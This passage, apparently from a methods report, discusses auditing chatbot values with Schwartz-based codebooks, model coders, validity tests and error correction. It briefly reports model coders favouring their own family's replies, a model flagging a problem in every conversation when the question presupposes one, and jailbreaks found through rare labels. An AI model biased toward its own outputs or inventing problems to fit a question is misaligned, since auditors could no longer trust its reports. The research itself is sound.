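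Auditors should count refusals separately. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that GPT-4 declined to answer when given contradictory definitions for a logic task. A model that refuses to apply a swapped codebook has at least detected the conflict. Auditors could tell the model that the labels are arbitrary, but they would then have to include the same instruction in the real audit.

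The swap is a severe test, and a model that fails it may still follow a definition that departs only slightly from ordinary usage. People might also make mistakes if "security" suddenly meant independence, but neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues compared the models with human coders. Passing the test shows that a model can attach a new label to a familiar concept, but not that it can apply an unfamiliar boundary between two concepts.

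### Why a machine draft may hide the problem

When a language model drafts a codebook, its definitions may restate the meanings it already associates with the labels. Some drafting prompts encourage this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, for example, asked GPT-5.5 for synonyms and close paraphrases of each label, though it also gave the model the source article and checked the results. If the draft defines tradition as respecting the wishes of parents or elders, a model coder will give much the same codes whether it follows the definition or its own idea of tradition. The coder could also pass checks that use shuffling or neutral names, because the mistake is in the definition.

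None of these studies tests this hypothesis directly. The closest evidence comes from Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each explanation was to the definitions used in six datasets. Models tended to be more accurate when their own concept was closer to the dataset's definition (a partial correlation of 0.41, controlling for the dataset). Definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvements corrected only 34.8 percent of the errors that models made when they had just the name of the task. When given a definition from a different dataset, the models changed many of their answers but reported about the same confidence. Auditors therefore cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to reveal a bad definition.

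The evidence on model-written definitions is less clear. Mohammadi and colleagues found that they often led to better classification than expert definitions. For posts about mental health, GPT-4 scored 0.55 with its own definitions and 0.46 with the experts', where 1 is perfect. But it wrote a new definition for each post after seeing similar posts with their correct labels, so those examples could explain the advantage.

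A more accurate model coder would not fix a badly drafted codebook. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith separate errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying it, and argue that better models reduce only the second kind. They add that human annotators would ask what an unclear category means, while a model can use the category without flagging the problem.

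Auditors could test the hypothesis with replies that would get different labels under the everyday and theoretical meanings. Suppose they collect 40 replies that urge the user to obey her parents but do not mention custom. In Schwartz's theory, these express conformity. The table shows how many the model coder might mark as tradition in two hypothetical cases.

| Prompt | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
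| Names of the values only | 30 | 30 |
| Machine-drafted entries | 31 | 31 |
| Entries based on Schwartz's text | 6 | 29 |

In both cases, the draft adds almost nothing to what the model already associates with the word "tradition". In case A, the model follows a better definition when given one, so the auditors should replace the entry. In case B, the better definition has almost no effect, so they should try neutral codes, expert-coded examples or another model.

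## Testing construct validity when agreement is high

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) reports an extreme case of high reliability without matching evidence of validity. The European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI received 857 submissions from companies, public authorities, citizens and others, of which 348 contained both free text and survey answers. The researchers had a Qwen model score each of these 348 texts from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability (being able to explain an AI system's decisions). They compared the scores with each respondent's survey answers.

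Five runs produced almost identical scores. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.994 on every scale. But the scores' correlations with the survey were very low.

| Score from the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

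If the two methods measured the same three constructs, the correlations on the diagonal would be high and the others clearly lower. But the highest is 0.18, and the rights score correlates almost as strongly with the survey answers about explainability as with those about rights. With 348 submissions, that difference of 0.02 could easily be chance.

Random noise in the survey is an unlikely explanation. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Even if the survey items had a reliability of only 0.5, the correlations without noise would be about 0.04 for safety and 0.25 for rights.

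Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that the two methods measure different things. The prompt was about whether a text talks about safety risks, while the survey was about how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who mentions safety in a submission expresses concern, so the text score hardly separates mild from strong concern. Submissions are also public, and submitters may be writing for regulators, customers and competitors. On a standardised scale, business associations scored 1.00 higher in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities scored 0.70 lower. The researchers therefore do not treat the survey as the truth.

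On this reading, the study can show only that the text scores should not replace the survey answers, however reproducible the scores are. They may still describe the texts accurately. Testing that would require people to code the submissions for expressed concern so that their codes could be compared with the scores, which the study does not do.

Likewise, if a chatbot's replies often support independence but its answers to a values questionnaire do not, the codebook is not necessarily wrong. To judge the codebook, auditors need evidence about the replies themselves.

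### What published studies check

Most researchers collect only one kind of evidence of validity. Desai and colleagues recorded how researchers had validated the results of 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported only one kind of evidence for 28 tasks and no validation for eight. The most common kind overall was convergent evidence, a comparison with an accepted measure of the same concept. In one paper, a model labelled headlines for four concepts, but the researchers validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question.

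The accepted measures were often weak themselves. For 16 tasks, researchers compared the model with another computational method, and most of those who used an off-the-shelf tool did not check that it worked on their texts. Five papers gave no agreement figures for their human labels. Some researchers checked only small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. A value that appears in 2 percent of posts would appear about once in a sample of 50.

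These 27 papers are the first of their kind in eight leading journals, so later work may be more careful. Still, a value audit that reported only a high alpha with human coders would follow common practice.

### Five tests for a value codebook

The table sets out a broader set of tests. Each one can fail even when coders agree almost perfectly.

| Test | Procedure | Result that counts against validity |
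|---|---|---|
| Expert review | People who know the theory but did not write the codebook compare its rules with the theory | Part of a value has no rule, or a rule has no support in the theory |
| Independent measure | Measure the same values in the same replies by another sound method | The two measures correlate weakly, although both are reliable and have the same target |
| Separation | Compare each code with independent measures of all ten values, and code some near-misses | A code tracks another value as closely as its own, or coders apply it to the near-misses |
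| Contrast | Code replies written to express different values | A code is about as common in replies written for another value as in those written for its own |
| Circle | Check which other codes appear in the contrast replies | Codes for opposed values appear as often as codes for neighbouring ones |

Expert reviewers should look for gaps as well as errors. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), two experts checked a set of 140 value statements to make sure it covered every region of Schwartz's circle. Codebook reviewers can also check that the rules cover every part of each value.

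Auditors could get an independent measure by asking readers who have never seen the codebook to rate each reply. Schwartz's questionnaires describe people by what matters to them, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale. Readers could use the same scale to rate how well a reply's advice fits someone who wants to make their own decisions. The auditors would then check whether replies with the self-direction code get higher ratings than those without it. Giving the chatbot a questionnaire would measure the wrong thing, as the survey did in the consultation study.

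The totals can be wrong even when the correlation is good, so the auditors should also read some of the replies that received the code despite low ratings.

Auditors should check that a code separates its value from neighbouring ones. Suppose the self-direction code correlates at 0.58 with readers' ratings for self-direction, but also at 0.56 with their ratings for stimulation. The code may then measure enthusiasm for change of any kind. Neighbouring values should correlate to some extent, so the auditors should look for a clearly lower correlation with the stimulation ratings but not expect zero.

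Near-misses test the boundary more directly. Desai and colleagues give the example of a code for feeling unsafe in a neighbourhood, which researchers could test on posts that complain about the neighbourhood but mention no danger. For self-direction, a near-miss might be a reply advising an employee to redesign the report template because her manager will be impressed. Under the entry's exclusion rule, this reply should be coded as achievement. If coders mark most such replies as self-direction, the code is too broad.

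*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) includes a prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values, based on published descriptions. The prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and adds that the person values status, prestige and control. An auditor could produce contrasting replies by adapting these prompts and having a model answer 20 advice questions once for each value, which gives 200 replies. Coders should not know which prompt produced which reply.

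If the self-direction code appears in 18 of the 20 replies written for self-direction and 2 of the 20 written for conformity, it has passed an easy test. If the figures are 16 and 13, the code mainly reflects something both sets share, such as a polite remark that the choice is the user's.

The test is easy to pass because a model told to value power may write about little else. The auditor can make it harder by telling the model not to name the value and to keep the length and tone the same. A more serious problem arises if the model that writes the replies and the model that codes them share a mistake about a value. For example, if both equate tradition with obeying one's parents, the code will pass. Experts therefore need to check that the replies express the values as Schwartz defines them, or write some of the replies themselves.

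The contrast replies also show whether the codes relate to one another as the theory's circle predicts. The table gives two hypothetical results for the 20 replies written to express self-direction.

| Code | Position relative to self-direction | Codebook A | Codebook B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Same value | 18 | 18 |
| Stimulation | Neighbour | 8 | 2 |
| Universalism | Neighbour | 6 | 3 |
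| Security | Opposed | 1 | 9 |
| Conformity | Opposed | 1 | 8 |

Coders find self-direction in 18 replies with either codebook, so that code alone would not distinguish the codebooks. With codebook B, however, coders also find security and conformity in many of the replies. Perhaps its entries for these two values cover any suggestion to talk to one's parents first. The auditors should read the replies before deciding whether the entries are too broad, because some replies may really support opposed values.

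### Should chatbot replies form Schwartz's circle?

Schwartz's circle describes differences between people, so the theory may not predict a circle in the audit's ordinary replies, even though running the circle test on those would be simpler. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers find the circle. They subtract each person's average rating, because some people rate everything highly, and correlate the values across people. They then draw a map that places values with higher correlations closer together.

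Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item values questionnaire 300 times per prompt and compared the results with data from 53,472 people. With the standard instructions, the models' answers lacked the circular structure of the human data. When the prompt told a model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as someone who obeys all rules and laws, the structure closely resembled the human one. Yehudai and colleagues also assigned values and found the same circular structure in seven models. The match with the human structure ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, depending on the model and on how the researchers combined the personas.

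These results show that models can reproduce how values go together in people. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot with no assigned value, because it may not vary as people do. Zheng and colleagues had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 statements, with ten runs per model at each of two temperature settings. Some models gave almost the same ranking every time. When the variation disappeared, the researchers treated the structure as undefined because there was nothing to correlate. The other results differed between model families, and a model could match the human structure poorly for particular groups of values even if the overall match was good.

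Models do differ from one another, but in other ways. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other topics. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model endorses statements about inner experience, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) had already found a similar problem with personality tests. People's answers largely fitted the theoretical structure, but the models' answers had no meaningful structure. Answers can be consistent and still have this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which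 items on a personality scale agreed well with one another even though the human model of personality fitted the answers badly.

The evidence from free text is more encouraging. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, describes a method that measures values in free text and largely recovers Schwartz's circle. The review suggests that some of the failures may come from the questionnaires rather than the absence of the construct. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a circle, though with five factors instead of ten values. In that circle, rule-following is close to social responsibility and opposite risk-taking.

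But a model coder's own associations could produce Schwartz's circle of values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found directions inside language models that correspond to the ten values and are arranged much as Schwartz's theory predicts. A coder with these associations might add conformity whenever it codes tradition, and so reproduce the predicted arrangement even though its codes are wrong. The choice of questions can also affect which values appear together. A batch about family businesses could pair tradition with power, although the theory does not place them side by side.

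Expert codes for the same replies help separate these explanations. If only the experts' codes form a circle, the problem is probably in the codebook or the model coder. If neither set forms one, the replies may lack that structure, which would not be evidence against the codebook. If only the model coder's codes form a circle, it probably comes from the coder.

*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found that models including GPT-4o favoured tradition over conformity at a rate of 0.70 and conformity over stimulation at 0.80, but were evenly divided between tradition and stimulation. This is evidence against a fixed ranking of values. It has little bearing on Schwartz's circle, because the circle describes which values go together, not how they rank.

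### Errors that depend on the text or the speaker

A codebook can pass these tests overall and still give misleading comparisons if the coder makes different mistakes with different groups of texts. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 detailed instructions and four worked examples for each of 19 codes, and tested them on interviews the sociologists had coded.

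GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer 90.9 percent of the time, but its average F1 was only 0.41 because most codes were rare. All three models applied most codes too often, some more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 found them about three times as often.

Ashwin and colleagues tested for bias by checking whether a model's errors were related to characteristics of the speaker, such as refugee status, sex, education and income, and found that they were for many of the codes. This bias changed some of the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child, but in GPT-3.5's codes the difference was reversed and not significant. GPT-3.5's codes also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy,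 which the sociologists' codes did not support. Small programs trained on the sociologists' codes showed this kind of bias for only one code in 19.

These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a few mistakes can badly distort a comparison if they favor one side. Suppose self-direction appears in 30 of 100 family replies and 30 of 100 work replies. The model coder wrongly adds it to 12 family replies and misses it in 12 work replies. It is right 88 percent of the time, alpha with the experts is about 0.71, and the overall share is correct at 30 percent. Yet the measured share would be 42 percent for family advice and 18 percent for work advice. Auditors can detect this by counting false positives and false negatives separately for each topic, chatbot and group of users they plan to compare.

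A model coder's accuracy can also depend on the position a text takes. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, three model coders underestimated the share of texts opposing abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points and labelled too many texts neutral. None of the four prompting methods tested solved the problem for every model. A value coder with a similar bias might miss conformity in replies that recommend it on a controversial subject, yet easily find it in advice about office manners.

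The codes may also depend on who wrote the text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used two models to code morals that people and GPT-4o had drawn from stories for Schwartz's ten values. The table shows how often each coder found none of the ten.

| Model coder | Morals written by people | Morals written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini | 4.8% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o's morals may really express more values, or model coders may recognise a value more easily when a model has put it into words. Having experts code both sets would help distinguish these explanations. The rate for human morals also differed more than sevenfold between coders, but both coders ranked the values in the same order by the size of the gap between human and model morals. A comparison may therefore hold across coders even when the individual percentages change.

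### Why accurate labelling does not repair a mistaken concept

Errors of this kind are visible because the experts' labels differ from the model's. If the codebook leaves out something important, both sets of labels can be wrong in the same way. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith demonstrate this by simulating a study of how peaceful protests affect the vote against a government. In the simulated data, peaceful protests raise that vote slightly and violent ones lower it sharply. One codebook excludes violent events, and the other does not mention violence.

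Each of the 250 simulations combined 10,000 model labels with 1,000 expert labels, using a statistical method that corrects the model's errors. With the complete codebook, the estimates were centred on the true effect and a more accurate model made them more precise, but with the incomplete codebook they were wrong at every level of model accuracy. The correction could not fix this because it brings the model's labels into line with the experts', and the experts had faithfully applied a definition that mixed two kinds of event.

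The simulation doesn't measure how often this happens in real studies, since Halterman and Keith built in an omission that mattered. The same reasoning applies to an audit. Suppose two chatbots each express self-direction in 30 of 100 replies, but the codebook does not exclude courtesies such as "it's your call". The first chatbot uses such a phrase in 24 other replies and the second in six. Experts and model coders who apply the codebook perfectly will report self-direction in 54 percent of the first chatbot's replies and 36 percent of the second's. The auditors would conclude that the first chatbot encourages independence 50 percent more often than the second, when the two differ only in how often they use courtesies.

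An expert reviewer might catch the mistake by asking where Schwartz's theory counts a courtesy as support for independence. Near-misses would also reveal it if someone had thought to include replies that contain the phrase but don't otherwise support independence.

### Are expert labels only one reading?

Several of these tests rely on experts, so a critic could object that they merely replace the model's reading with someone else's. This objection applies to the study of refugee interviews, in which Ashwin and colleagues define bias as a pattern in the departures from the sociologists' codes. If the sociologists themselves read refugees' answers differently from hosts' answers, programs trained on their codes could do the same and still pass the test.

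Some differences between readings come from different definitions, as with the word "protest". In a value audit, choosing Schwartz's theory settles many of these differences.

Experts can also disagree while using the same definition. Halterman and Keith propose that a codebook is complete when it covers every aspect that specialists consider relevant and two experts who work separately with it agree almost perfectly. Value codebooks can aim for that coverage, but near-perfect agreement is probably out of reach, since trained specialists in the *ValuesML* project had an alpha of only 0.49 for 19 values. Halterman and Keith limit their argument to tasks where a full codebook gives each text one correct label, and value coding only partly meets that condition.

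Expert labels still have an advantage over a model's. Desai and colleagues argue that when a concept is vague, nobody can trace a model's interpretation to a scholarly tradition or an identifiable group. An expert who labels a reply "tradition" can cite the passage in Schwartz that supports the choice, and a colleague who disagrees can cite another. Readers of the audit can then judge the disagreement.

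Auditors should therefore publish each expert's codes as well as the agreed ones. Auditors with a larger and more varied panel can also compare the model's codes with those of different groups of people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) makes this comparison by gender, race and education.

Suppose three experts each code 200 replies from an old version of a chatbot and 200 from a new one.

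| | Self-direction, old version | Self-direction, new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 27% | 38% | +11 points |
| Expert 2 | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Expert 3 | 35% | 45% | +10 points |

The experts disagree about how common self-direction is, so the auditors should give a range for each version. But all three find a similar increase, so that finding does not depend on whose reading is right. If the changes had been +11, +1 and −6 points, the average would still show an increase of 2 points, but only because of the first expert's reading.

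## Auditing a deployed model with the codebook

If three experts read 400 replies and all find more self-direction in a new version of a chatbot, their finding describes those replies. An audit extends such a finding to the replies the chatbot gives in use. Auditors state a claim, sample conversations, code the replies, correct the totals for coding errors, compare models or versions, and report the result.

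Auditors should state the claim they want to test before they choose a sample, because the claim determines which replies they need. "Chatbot A is traditional" is too vague, since it could refer to any topic, language or year. A better claim is that in English-language advice about family and work during May, tradition is expressed in a larger share of chatbot A's replies than chatbot B's. The auditors should write this down before they see any results, or they may report whichever difference came out largest. Even if two chatbots do not differ on any of ten values, ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant difference.

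Real conversations show what users ask, but usually only the developer has them. Outside auditors can write realistic questions and put the same ones to every chatbot, but the results cover only those questions, which may not be typical of what users ask.

### Values in the Wild

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) applied machine-made categories to real conversations with Claude, starting with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku filtered out those that didn't call for subjective judgement, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and, without a codebook of definitions, named the values in Claude's replies, using one to four words per value. It produced 3,307 different labels and used about four per conversation.

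After the filter removed 391,790 conversations, the most common labels among the rest were "helpfulness" (23.4 percent), "professionalism" (22.9 percent) and "transparency" (17.4 percent). Helpfulness was found in about 72,000 conversations, or 10 percent of the original sample. Other labels depended on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice.

Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the extracted values in 98.8 percent of cases (79 of 80). This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists usually look reasonable to a reader, but it leaves three things untested.

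The reviewers' check may not show how many values the model missed. They thought of values they would have listed and checked that the model's list covered them well. People who can see a plausible list may not think of what it lacks, so a stricter test would have them write their own lists first. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another. Three-quarters of the labels occurred less than 0.04 percent of the time, so a typical label would probably not appear among 80 conversations.

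The check also did not cover the grouping. Software converted the labels into vectors and clustered them, and a Claude model named the clusters. The researchers had fixed the number of top-level groups at five, and they edited names and descriptions by hand. The largest group, practical values, accounts for 31.4 percent of all value expressions. Moving a few common labels to another group would change that figure even if the replies stayed the same. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs of the same analysis tool on the same data will produce different clusters.

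Finally, the reviewers did not test whether the labels measure a well-defined construct. Huang and colleagues count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. In one published example, a user asks a chatbot to shorten the title of a shop listing for artificial cakes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the reply with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. These labels fit the study's broad definition. But "helpful" is one of Schwartz's markers for benevolence, so an auditor who converted "helpfulness" into benevolence would count the shortened title as an expression of care.

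### Categories from data or from a theory of human values

Huang and colleagues chose this approach because they doubt that theories of human values suit AI models. Few of the human frameworks they examined include values such as logical coherence. Yet practical and epistemic values, which concern getting things done and reasoning well, made up more than half of the value expressions they found. A codebook with only Schwartz's ten values would have no suitable code for many of these expressions.

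They also argue that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" is unlikely to reveal much about its behaviour. This is a strong objection to giving a chatbot a questionnaire designed for people, but a weaker one to coding its replies, because a reply that tells a tired user to take a week off and enjoy it recommends pleasure whether or not the model has anything like a desire for it.

The taxonomy cannot simply replace a theory-based codebook. Huang and colleagues report that every value in Schwartz's theory seems to have an equivalent in their taxonomy. For example, they match stimulation with "intellectual curiosity and exploration", but Schwartz places curiosity and exploration under self-direction. Converting the counts this way would overstate stimulation and understate self-direction.

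Auditors can use both theory-derived codes and codes drawn from the replies if they keep the two separate. The ten theory-derived codes support claims about Schwartz's values, and the extra codes can cover things the theory omits, such as clarity and rigour. Open-ended extraction can also reveal things nobody thought to look for, and it does not need accurate rates to do this. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards, and they reported these to Anthropic's safety teams.

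### Who uses the results

Other researchers have reused the taxonomy or its extraction prompt in new studies. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) starts with 276 of the taxonomy's categories and keeps those relevant to judging who is at fault in a moral dispute. It warns that the categories reflect assistant-style chats with one family of models. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reuses much of the extraction prompt's wording but gives the model a closed list of 15 values.

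In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a model writes a short definition for each of about 266 clusters. It works only from the cluster's name and description, so a mistake in the grouping can become part of the definition.

In Anthropic's successor study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), researchers grouped the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 values. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, the researchers reduced these codes to four axes, including warmth versus rigour.

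The differences between models were small. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If both models' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about one, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time. The four axes together capture only 15 percent of the variation.

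Anthropic takes the match between these profiles and the impressions of its staff and users as a sign that the method measures something real. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions of its models is not an independent check.

Anthropic suggests that value profiles could become part of its checks before and after it releases a model. It cites no legal requirement for the study. For now, the users appear to be researchers and a developer that studies its own models.

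### Keeping ratings, choices and replies apart

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) starts from Schwartz's ten values instead. It tests whether different ways of asking a model about values give the same answer, using 5,144 situations and 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, each shown in both orders, and wrote its own reply. The table lists the two values that ranked highest in each task, averaged over the models, and the claim that each task can support.

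| Task | Leading values | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a response by itself | Conformity, benevolence | What the model endorses when nothing competes with it |
| Choose between two responses | Self-direction, conformity | What the model picks in that particular conflict |
| Write a reply | Benevolence, security | What a named scorer finds in the text |

An audit that averaged these profiles would not accurately describe how a model rates, compares or writes responses. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but it preferred a different response in all eight comparisons that included it. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own reply, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control.

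Models' ratings helped predict their choices. Among the 17 configurations with enough data, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Ten configurations passed all the researchers' checks for reporting that relationship. But a 40-item values questionnaire barely predicted the values in free replies, with a rank correlation of 0.04 across 14 configurations.

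The values found in the replies also depended on the scorer, the program that turned each text into a value profile. One scorer detected no value in 47 percent of the replies, while another detected several in 96 percent. When three people coded 200 replies for the ten values, their agreement on whether a value was present was only 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa). Scorers differed in how well they matched the majority codes, so auditors should test a scorer on their own material before relying on it.

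Chetvergov and colleagues required usable value scores for at least 80 percent of the items in each of their four collections of situations before comparing value profiles across tasks. No configuration met that standard, so they did not claim that ratings, choices and replies express the same values. They also did not treat missing scores as evidence that a value was absent. Value audits need to follow the same rule for missing scores when a model coder refuses to code a reply or returns unreadable output.

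### GPT-4o as author and judge

The second theory-based study, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), presents models with conflicts between values. The researchers chose 12 pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's theory and designed three scenarios for each. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse and has to choose between achievement and benevolence. GPT-4o filled in the details and wrote 1,440 questions, which ten other models answered. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 6, how much each answer's author resembled a person guided by a given value.

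Expressed values changed easily with the prompt. The researchers asked each model for a neutral decision, for advice from someone who favours a value, and for advice from someone on the opposite side. Scores followed the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, and switching sides changed the score by 2.46 points on average. When the prompt described an emergency and demanded an immediate choice, security became relatively more important in all ten models and hedonism less so.

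An audit has to reproduce the conditions its conclusions cover. If a company instructs its chatbot to speak as a cautious financial adviser, a test without that instruction could misrepresent the chatbot's values.

A further problem is that GPT-4o both worded the scenarios and did the rating. The researchers' templates fixed the conflict in each scenario, but if GPT-4o misread a value, the same mistake could affect both the scenario and the rating without showing in the scores.

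Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 150 answers with those of three students. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with the students' ratings, about the same as the students' average correlation with one another (0.76). However, the students were majoring in data science, so this was not a test against experts in Schwartz's theory. Correlation also can't detect whether GPT-4o rated every answer one point too high.

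### One model family in every role

A language model can draft a codebook, apply it, and be the subject of the audit. Anthropic's two studies come close to combining all three roles. Claude models extracted the original labels from Claude's replies. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the value codes in the July 2026 study, and it was also one of the three models under study. However, people grouped the labels between the two studies, and Anthropic checked the coding by hand and with 800 conversations translated into eight languages.

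Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasises helpfulness. They add that Claude may also be better at recognising the principles behind its own replies. Both are plausible. But their main result, that helpfulness was the most common label, is also what this bias would produce, and their study cannot distinguish the bias from a real pattern in Claude's replies.

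There is strong evidence that models favour their own work when making choices. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues asked models to choose between their own earlier reply and alternatives from the datasets. All 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria preferred their own reply. The median preference was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the alternative) to +1 (always choosing their own).

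This does not show that models recognise their own writing or code it unfairly. The models had written their replies freely for the situation, so the replies may have fitted their preferences better than the alternatives. Choosing the better reply is also a different task from deciding whether a reply expresses tradition.

Evidence about rating and coding is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of questionnaire answers with the scores models had given themselves. The average correlation was 0.85 for the two OpenAI models and 0.88 for the other eight, so GPT-4o's ratings did not match its own family's scores more closely. However, the models had to state their score before explaining it, so a judge that saw the whole answer could have copied the number. The gap in *Lessons Without Borders?* is no clearer evidence, because both GPT-4o and Gemini found values more often in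 GPT-4o's texts than in people's.

In a direct test, coders from two model families code replies from both families, with expert coding as the reference. The table shows a hypothetical result for benevolence, as a percentage of replies.

| Coder | Chatbot A's replies | Chatbot B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20 | 20 |
| Model from chatbot A's family | 30 | 22 |
| Model from chatbot B's family | 23 | 29 |

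Each model codes more benevolence in its own family's replies, although the experts find no difference. If both models instead gave chatbot A the higher figure, its replies might really express more benevolence, or both models might be responding to the same quirk of style, and we would need the experts' codes to tell which.

Using a coding model from another family removes one possible source of favouritism, but it does not remove the misreadings that models share. In the value-conflict study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with a Qwen model's (0.80) than with the students' (0.75). A second model therefore cannot replace experts who code a reference sample without knowing which chatbot wrote each reply. People who know the theory should also approve the codebook, especially since different models draft different codebooks from the same material.

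Hiding the chatbot's name is easy but only partly effective. Huang and colleagues left it out of their extraction prompt but noted that Claude was often still recognisable.

A developer can share some of the work, as Anthropic did in a 2026 pilot. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote their own research questions about how people use Claude, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. The groups could publish findings that Anthropic might dislike, and Anthropic reviewed their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

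This arrangement let outsiders decide what to measure, but Claude still did the coding. For privacy reasons, the groups never saw the conversations, so they could not code a reference sample from them. Anthropic warns that the published accuracy figures for its tool come from classifying topics and do not apply to judgements about the model's behaviour. It also found that Claude will report a problem in every conversation if the question requires one, so a value codebook should always let the coder answer "none".

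### Correcting the rates

Once experts have coded a reference sample, the auditors can estimate how far the model coder's errors distort its totals. They need two figures: sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of replies without the value that the coder correctly leaves unmarked. The corrected rate is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

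Suppose a model coder with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent marks tradition in 14 percent of chatbot A's replies and 9.5 percent of chatbot B's. The corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 12 percent, for chatbot A and (0.095 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 6 percent, for chatbot B. Chatbot A appears to express tradition about one and a half times as often as chatbot B before the correction, and twice as often after it.

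That calculation assumes the coder is equally good at finding tradition in both chatbots' replies. But chatbot A might name customs openly, while chatbot B only hints at them, as in "your grandfather would have wanted the shop to stay open". If the coder finds only half of chatbot B's cases, chatbot B's corrected rate is (0.095 − 0.05) ÷ 0.45, or 10 percent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 replies from each chatbot.

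| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B, sensitivity 80% | Chatbot B, sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that express tradition | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| Of these, found by the coder | 96 | 48 | 50 |
| Other replies wrongly marked | 44 | 47 | 45 |
| Total marked | 140 | 95 | 95 |

The coder's total for chatbot B is 95 in both cases. Only expert codes for chatbot B's own replies can show whether the true difference is six percentage points or two. With 1,000 replies per chatbot, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points for the six-point estimate and from about −3 to 7 for the two-point estimate. Uncertainty about the error rates widens both intervals.

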